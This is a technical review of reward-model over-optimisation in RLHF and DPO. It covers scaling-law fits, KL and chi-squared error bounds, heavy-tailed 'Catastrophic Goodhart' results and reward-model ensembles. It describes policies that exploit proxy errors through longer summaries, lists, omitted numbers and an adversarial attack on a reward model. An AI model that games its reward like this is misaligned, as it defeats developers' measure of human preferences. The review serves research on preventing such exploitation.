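| Height of peak | g²/(4h) | h · e^(g/h − 1) |
| Back to zero at d = | g/h | e^(g/h) |

Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = g/(2h), which a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum gold score. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times the peak's divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times its own peak's divergence.

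Suppose g = 0.8 and h = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 0.8 when the divergence is 4 nats, or n ≈ 147, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. With coefficients like these, nobody would sample enough to make best-of-n worse than the model it started from. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on divergence, and some PPO runs in Coste and colleagues' experiments passed 150 nats.

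Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Both curves are empirical, though, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies over-optimised less. For reinforcement learning, g could be held constant across proxy sizes, while h fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A small fall in h has a large effect because h appears in an exponent. With g = 0.6, for example, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.5.

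More data also raised the gold score, but the coefficients did not vary with the amount of data in any clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the policy made less difference, though only two sizes were compared, which is too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

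Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to over-optimise. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A policy can change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score, so divergence does not measure the amount of optimisation consistently across methods.

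Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would have. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. With a single proxy trained on noisy labels, they found that a penalty of β = 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly lowered the final gold score. That is compatible with the earlier result, since a penalty that works like early stopping can also stop the policy well before its peak. (Their main subject, ensembles, is another way to delay the decline.)

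### Methods without an explicit reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons, using β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward in the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs when a policy is trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The study trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Across seven values of β, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy's divergence from the reference increased. Runs with a low β, which constrains the policy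 only loosely, often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and its win rate declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't determine its exact form.

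Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which very different policies can minimise. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of the same two responses, with opposite outcomes, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probabilities. That includes a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5, and one that gives each a probability of one in a million and almost always produces a third response that appears in no comparison. The KL-regularised objective has only one optimum when the reward is known, but DPO learns the reward and the policy together, and the comparisons don't determine the third response's reward. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

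The Pythia models are small and old, but *RePO* (2025), which introduces a direct method without a reference policy, reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits its win rates on two newer tests. Divergence can't be measured without a reference policy, so d is instead the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses during training. The coefficients are therefore not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, although the curve has the same shape.

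### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the missing law for data size. They argue that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows in proportion to √min(log M, K). Divergence beyond roughly log M nats brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

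The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K), which has the same form as the gain of the exact optimum for normally distributed rewards. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so the policy cannot expect to gain more than the best of 2M random draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). If only a fraction p of responses suit a given prompt, pM replaces M. When every response suits every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence, log(1 + 2M), from 8.7 to 13.3 nats and the limit on the gain by only 24 per cent.

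Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak average gold gain from best-of-n. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 for log M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did.

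The experiments are good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the theory. In the theory, data about one response give no information about another, so a policy could gain nothing by choosing among responses that are all new. In the experiments, using the proxies to choose among new responses did produce gains, because reward models generalise. The larger datasets also had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest covered only two prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The experiments did not train any policies. The second test approximated the KL-regularised optimum by reweighting the sampled responses by e^(r/β), and it gave similar results.

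### Training newer policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and write down which is better. "Thinking" judges reason in writing first, while "answer-only" judges give the verdict directly. A 32-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for smaller judges. These judges then compared pairs of new stories from a policy as it trained with online DPO. All the models were from the Qwen3 family.

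At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed test set. But policies trained against the answer-only judges received the higher gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. A judge's accuracy on existing stories was therefore a poor guide to how well it withstood optimisation. It is unclear whether the reasoning caused this difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

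In these runs, a policy's Elo rating, which summarises wins in pairwise comparisons, fell between its peak and the end of training by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking judges. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would win about 59 per cent of comparisons with the final version in the first case and 68 per cent in the second, as judged by the gold model. In one run with a thinking judge, the rating fell from 803 to 501, which corresponds to a win rate of 85 per cent for the peak version.

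In some settings, the gold rating had not peaked. With an answer-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so a stronger penalty would only have limited the policy's improvement. With thinking judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end, at about step 460. This can be consistent with the finding that policy size hardly affects the divergence at the peak, since a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

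### What a gold model can show about human judgment

A gold model gives experimenters unlimited, consistent labels, so they can change the size of the proxy or the amount of data while keeping everything else fixed. They then measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gap between those labels and what people actually want. A person may choose a response that only appears to meet their intent, and a gold model trained on such choices will also reward responses that only appear to meet it.

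In the sponge riddle, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole when n = 30,000. The gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55 and the correct one at 0.48, so by the gold score the extra sampling had improved the response.

Checking a gold model against people in advance does not rule this out, because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the check. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of human-written stories. But in one setting where it clearly favoured the answer-only policy, 94 per cent of that policy's stories began with the same line. A different Qwen3 model compared stories from the best answer-only and thinking policies in two settings and chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, too near an even split to confirm the gold model's ranking.

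Experiments with a gold reward model probably miss some over-optimisation. If the gold model and the proxy share an error because they have similar pre-training or data, a policy that exploits the error raises both scores. The gold model's noiseless labels may also make the proxies better than proxies trained on human choices, which would reduce the over-optimisation measured. The difference in size between the two models increases it, because a proxy with a few million parameters is a much cruder copy of its gold model than a developer would normally accept.

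The DPO experiments avoid part of this problem. People, rather than GPT-4, labelled the training comparisons for the Reddit summaries, so the fall in win rates is not an artefact of synthetic labels. GPT-4 still has its own preferences, for instance about length or style. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Until such tests are done at several levels of optimisation, the position of a gold-score peak is a poor basis for choosing β or a stopping point in a system trained on human judgments.

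## Why do reward errors grow as the policy leaves the reference, and when does the KL penalty fail?

Developers measure a reward model's error on responses like those in its training data, but optimisation is affected by its error on the responses the policy produces. Suppose the reference policy generated the training data and gives each of 10,000 responses the same probability. The reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 10. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √(10²/10,000) = 0.1, and a test on a few hundred responses would probably find no error. The error is 10 under a policy that always gives the overrated response.

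Training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, because maximising the proxy reward favours them. Liu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to this shift in the distribution of responses, combined with uncertainty about responses that the data cover poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because the data lack people's judgements of responses they were never shown. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) analyses the simplest case, where each response has its own reward parameter. In this case, fitting the reward to a finite dataset by maximum likelihood leads to over-optimisation as the developer loosens the limit on KL divergence.

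### How far the error can grow

For a given prompt, let e(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its true reward, and let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). An average under π equals an average under π_ref weighted by w, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[e] = E_πref[w · e] ≤ √(E_πref[w²]) · √(E_πref[e²]).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The factor before it depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_πref[(w − 1)²]. Since w averages 1 under π_ref, E_πref[w²] = 1 + χ², and therefore

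E_π[e] ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

In the example, w is 10,000 for the overrated response and 0 for the others, so 1 + χ² = 10,000. The bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is exactly the policy's error. Its KL divergence is only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats. χ² and the KL divergence are the same for any policy that gives only responses from a group with a total reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged.

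The KL divergence is the average of log w over the policy's responses, while 1 + χ² is the average of w. A few responses with very large w can therefore add little to the KL divergence but a lot to χ². The table assumes a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

| Policy | KL (nats) | √(1 + χ²) | Largest possible expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers from the 1-in-10,000 group | 9.2 | 100 | 10 |
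| Answers from that group 10% of the time | 0.60 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| KL-regularised optimum, normally distributed rewards | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The second and fourth policies have the same KL divergence, but the possible error is more than five times as large for the second. A KL limit therefore does not determine how well the reward model's measured accuracy carries over to the new policy. Huang and colleagues point out that the chi-squared divergence quantifies this.

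These are worst cases, and the bound is loose if the errors are largely unrelated to w. But training on the proxy reward raises w where e is high, which moves the policy towards the worst case.

A constant reward error cancels when we subtract the expected reward under π_ref, so the error in a policy's estimated gain over π_ref is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward error e. If the comparisons came from another distribution, that distribution replaces π_ref in the bound, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy close to π_ref. The penalty then gives less protection against reward errors.

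### Shifted prompts and clipped penalties

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses this bound to study the gap between the objective a developer computes and the one the developer cares about. The computed objective uses a learned reward, a finite sample of prompts and responses, and an approximate KL penalty. The paper splits the gap into sampling error, reward-shift error and clipping error.

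Tang and colleagues' reward-shift error is the bound above, applied to prompts and responses together. It is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. Suppose 1 per cent of the labelled prompts are medical, and the developer deploys the model only on medical prompts. The prompt factor is then √100 = 10, even if the policy has not changed. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 the bound is uninformative once the product of the two factors exceeds 10. They also note that developers usually cannot observe the training error from pairwise comparisons.

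Developers estimate the penalty by averaging log w over sampled responses, and a few extreme values can make this average very noisy. Many implementations therefore clip log w to the range from −τ to τ, which causes the clipping error. For the policy that always answers from the 1-in-10,000 group, log w is 9.2, so clipping at τ = 5 understates the penalty by 4.2β, no matter how many responses are sampled.

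A larger τ reduces the clipping error but makes the sampling error harder to control. Tang and colleagues derive the threshold that minimises the sum of their bounds on these two errors. At 95 per cent confidence with four responses per prompt, this threshold clips about 14 per cent of responses when there are 1,000 prompts and 1.4 per cent when there are 100,000. This result assumes a fixed policy. If a developer trains on the clipped objective, the penalty per response stops growing at βτ, so the policy can make a response that has reached this limit even more likely without raising the penalty applied each time it is sampled.

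### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the gap between KL divergence and reward error can be unlimited. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how often extreme scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any number M and any positive ε, some policy has an expected proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

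The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high score t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate, without changing the proportions within either group. The expected score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of responses now scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. The table gives the divergence in nats for c = 10.

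| Probability of a score above t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | 500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

In the first row, the policy at t = 100,000 gives a high-scoring response once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Yet √(1 + χ²) is about 3,200, compared with about 320 at t = 1,000, so the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence approaches zero. By contrast, a policy that gains 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats for the exponential distribution and 50 nats for the normal. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tail is not heavy, a limit on the KL divergence always limits the gain in expected score.

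By that second theorem, if V is light-tailed and the KL divergence goes to zero, the expected true reward returns to its value under the reference policy. The proxy reward still grows without limit, and all the growth is error. No value of β prevents this, because the penalty is β times the divergence and so also goes to zero. The result applies to language models because their token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution over whole responses.

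The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the KL-regularised objective has no maximum, and other policies with very high scores may also have a high true reward. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They are more pessimistic about adjusting β to hold the divergence at a target. Based on a toy model, they conjecture that when most of the proxy reward comes from rare, extreme errors, a policy with a fixed divergence gains more by making those errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

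### Light-tailed, independent errors

By contrast, if V and X are independent under the reference policy and both have light tails, the true reward ends up distributed as if the developer had optimised it directly at the same β. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the expected true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero, if V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. This assumes that an optimum exists at every β, which requires tails thinner than any exponential.

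With the error, the same improvement in true reward still requires a larger KL divergence. Suppose V is normal with variance 1 and X is normal with variance 4. At β = 0.5 the true reward rises by 2, as it would without error, but the KL divergence is 10 nats instead of 2.

Kwa and colleagues find that tails matter in a similar way without a KL penalty, when responses are sampled from the reference policy and kept only if their proxy reward is above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. If the independent error's tail is thin enough, the average true reward grows without limit.

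### Tails in two reward models

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. But they can still look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama responses were close to normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

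Random samples give little information about very rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. Llama would almost never produce the best sequence they found, so a policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could draw all its responses from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't exclude a heavy tail. The tests also measured the proxy reward, which is the sum of the true reward and the error, rather than the error itself. However, it would be unusual for that sum to be light-tailed if both parts were heavy-tailed.

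### Errors that depend on quality

If the reward error has light tails and is independent of response quality, optimisation should keep improving the true reward. Gao and colleagues instead saw the true reward peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They allow that stronger searches might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had heavier tails than theirs.

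Such dependence can exist even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. In the counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. When the threshold on U is high, almost all the responses that pass it have V between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of these responses tends to 0, but the limit is 1, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass. Their point still holds, since the average true reward no longer grows without limit.

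The true reward falls if the errors are moved to poor responses. Suppose that X is zero except when V lies between −2 and −1, where it is again normal with variance 4. Responses with a proxy reward above 2 have an average true reward of 1.57. This average drops to 0.53 for a threshold of 3 and to −0.97 for a threshold of 4, well below the reference average of 0. Most responses that score above 2 are good, but most that score above 4 are bad responses with large errors. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even when the errors have light tails and average zero.

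### Bounded rewards at a realistic β

Bounding the rewards limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but the true reward can still fall sharply. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ordinary responses score 0.5 on each. One in 10,000 responses from the reference policy has a flaw that gives it a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is then only 0.01. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces flawed responses 1.5 per cent of the time. At β = 0.05, it produces them 69 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 5.7 nats. The expected proxy reward rises from 0.50 under the reference policy to 0.84, while the expected true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.16.

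In general, a flaw with reference probability p and an undeserved advantage g in proxy reward appears in most of the optimal policy's responses when β falls below about g/ln(1/p), which is 0.054 in this example. Developers seldom know p or g. Fu and colleagues trained with β = 0.005 on a reward between 0 and 1. With that β, most of the optimal policy's responses would have the example's flaw even if the reference policy produced it only once in 10^43 responses, though training would almost certainly never find a flaw that rare.

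This is why Huang and colleagues consider the KL penalty too weak even for bounded rewards. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-regularised optimum can make a response about e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which a later section examines, limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the two factors are about 500 million and 21.

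Experiments also show over-optimisation with bounded rewards. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scaled four reward models to the range from 0 to 1 and used them to pick the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 answers to each mathematics or multiple-choice question. A program checked the answers, so the true reward did not depend on another learned model. As the number of samples grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The models that wrote the answers were small and dated from 2024 or earlier.

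### Newer evidence on tails

Hsu and colleagues also estimated the tail of the reward distribution for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that it ranged from light to heavy. They call a bounded reward heavy-tailed if many responses score close to the maximum. In one example, increasing their tail parameter tenfold raises the share of responses within 0.1 of the maximum from 10 to 79 per cent. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy" in a different sense, so the light tails they found are consistent with these results. The estimates show that the reward distribution varies greatly between prompts, but they are not a test of the heavy-tail theorem.

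Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the theorem more directly in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They report that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 1), the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept increasing. The two diverged more clearly at higher powers.

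The experiment shows that extreme rewards can make a KL penalty fail in training as well as in theory. It does not fully isolate the effect of the tail, because the power also changes the scale of the rewards relative to β. GRPO standardises rewards within groups of responses, which may offset part of that change.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues produced extreme rewards without altering the reward function. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the policy's token IDs directly, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn high rewards for meaningless text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model eventually declined.

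An ordinary training pipeline would convert the tokens to text first, so the attack used a route that a deployed policy normally lacks. The theorem also concerns the tail under the reference policy, whereas these rewards came from policies trained to exploit the reward model. Still, the result suggests that samples from the reference policy can miss extreme rewards that later appear during optimisation.

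Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to heavy tails than a KL-regularised policy. It increases a response's probability by at most a factor of n relative to the reference policy, so it can't reproduce the construction of Kwa and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, best-of-n's expected reward grows at most as a power of log n.

### When the penalty acts too late

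The KL penalty can also fail during training even when the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response. To come within ε of the best possible reward, the developer must make the penalty coefficient β about as small as ε. With such a weak penalty, the policy can drift away from the best responses early in training, and the penalty pulls it back strongly only once their probability is exponentially small. At β = 0.01, for example, the penalty adds only 0.01 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.07 to the reward for a response that is 1,000 times less likely than under the reference policy.

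Increasing β does not solve the problem in DPO either. The DPO loss does not determine the probability of responses that appear in no comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that β changes the size of the gradient from each comparison but not its direction, so raising it can't steer the policy away from those responses.

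## Does combining an ensemble of reward models stop exploitation?

An ensemble helps when its members overrate different responses, because a response that one member overrates gets an ordinary score from the others. How much it helps depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

### How much of the gain is real

As before, let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances v and s. By the earlier result for normally distributed rewards, the KL-regularised optimum raises the average true reward by v/β and the average error by s/β. The share of the proxy's gain that is real is therefore

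v / (v + s).

The same share applies to best-of-n sampling and any other method that chooses responses by proxy score alone. If a response scores 1 above average on the proxy, its expected true reward is v/(v + s) above average.

Now let the proxy be the mean of K reward models. Each model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

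[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Adding members shrinks the second term but leaves ρσ² untouched. With v and σ² both equal to 1, the real share of the gain is:

| Correlation between errors | One model | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 52.1% | 52.6% |

Five members already remove four fifths of the error variance that an unlimited number would remove.

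At a fixed β, the true reward rises by v/β whatever the error variance, so averaging helps by reducing the policy's divergence from the reference. With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 with either one model or five, but the divergence is 4 nats with one and 3.2 with five. Compared with one model at equal divergence, five models increase the gain in true reward by 12 per cent, and an unlimited number increase it by 15 per cent.

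Under these assumptions the true reward never falls. It can fall in the earlier example, where one response in 10,000 has a flaw that earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while ordinary responses score 0.5. Suppose the proxy is now the mean of five reward models, each of which gives flawed responses either 1 or 0. If only one model gives them 1, their mean score is 0.2 and optimisation makes them rarer. If three do, the mean is 0.6, and flawed responses outnumber ordinary ones when β falls below about 0.011, compared with 0.054 when the proxy is a single model that gives them 1. If all five do, the threshold is also 0.054, so the ensemble gives no protection.

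### Three rules and one formula

The mean of an ensemble includes part of every member's error, so one very high score can still raise it. The minimum avoids this, and Coste and colleagues point out that it prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. But the minimum also keeps the largest underestimate. In the normal example with ρ = 0.5, the minimum of five scores has an error variance of about 0.72, against 0.60 for the mean, so it is a noisier measure of quality. The extra noise is worth accepting if members disagree most about the responses that some of them overrate. The variance-penalised mean, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, relies on the same pattern of disagreement.

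Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that the members' scores approximate. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β · KL(Q, p) for the change. The lowest total it can reach is

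r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

This is the soft minimum from the discussion of combining people's rewards, with α = −1/β, so it approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches 0. If p is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, the variance-penalised mean with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of the ensemble's ten members give a suspicious response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

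| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −27.2 |

At β = 0.25, the adversary puts almost all the weight on the two low scores. This lowers the average to −2, and the KL penalty adds 0.25 × ln 5 ≈ 0.40, giving −1.60. The exact value cannot fall below the lowest member's score, but the normal approximation can, because a normal distribution extends below that score. Once β is below about 0.44, the approximation gives the response a lower reward than any of the ten models does.

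Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 per cent. But the main reason for pessimism is that an exploit may raise the scores of some members and not others, and in that case the scores are far from normal.

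The formula also assumes that the spread of the scores is calibrated, meaning that it matches the real uncertainty about the reward. It uses one β both to limit the adversary and to tie the policy to its reference. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the two coefficients can differ. At β = 0.01, which is in the range developers use, sharing the coefficient implies λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in some of their PPO runs. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a hand-tuned λ may compensate for poor calibration, but they report no experiments that test this.

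Pessimism is an assumption here. Averaging over the uncertain reward in the Bayesian account of the KL penalty gives β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is the pessimistic formula with both signs reversed. At β = 0.25 this gives the suspicious response a score of 1.94, which is above its mean because disagreement between the reward models now raises the score.

Neither version can correct an error that all the members make. If all ten wrongly score a response at 2, its combined reward is 2 at every β.

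### Ensembles of separately trained models

The first experiments date from 2023, when Coste and colleagues used ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum or a variance-penalised mean. All three rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules did not.

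Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, removed it with no notable loss of gold score. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved results, and a fifth member usually added little.

In the PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20 per cent when it trained on the variance-penalised mean. This suggests that the penalty worked by limiting how far the policy moved towards responses that some members scored much higher than others did.

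These members all started from one pretrained model. *Helping or Herding?* examined whether sharing a pretrained model limits an ensemble. It pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. It then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out examples, but their scores for optimised responses differed. When one model selected the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored that response much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run lowered the score less, so they would have been a poorer check on the selecting model.

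The researchers used the mean score from ensembles of five reward models to choose summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy 90 per cent of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3 per cent when they differed only in fine-tuning. Single models averaged 85.3 per cent. Results differed little between the rules for combining scores. The mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall, as the normal calculation would predict.

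In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score often fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This happened most often with single reward models. It also happened in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, but ensembles with different pretraining seeds showed it only when their members were the smallest size. Scores from a prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on the preference data, showed more over-optimisation than scores from the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble.

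Differences in the labels may partly explain why these results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues. Their label errors were added at random, so they favoured no particular kind of response. People made the summarisation and dialogue comparisons in *Helping or Herding?*, and their biases can favour the same feature in thousands of comparisons.

### Why members make the same mistakes

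*Helping or Herding?* describes five exploits that ensembles did not prevent, even when their reward models had different pretraining seeds. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the assistant responses in the preference data, but around half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the posts. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

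Shared data can produce this kind of agreement. In the Reddit data, people's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Suppose five reward models learn from this a bonus of about 0.010 per extra character, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between models. For a summary 200 characters longer than usual, the mean bonus is 2 and the variance is 0.04, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.02. The penalised reward keeps rising until the summary is 10,000 characters too long. The minimum of the five rewards never stops rising, because even the smallest bonus is positive. The models agree because they learned the same trend from the same data, which contain no summaries long enough to show where the trend ends.

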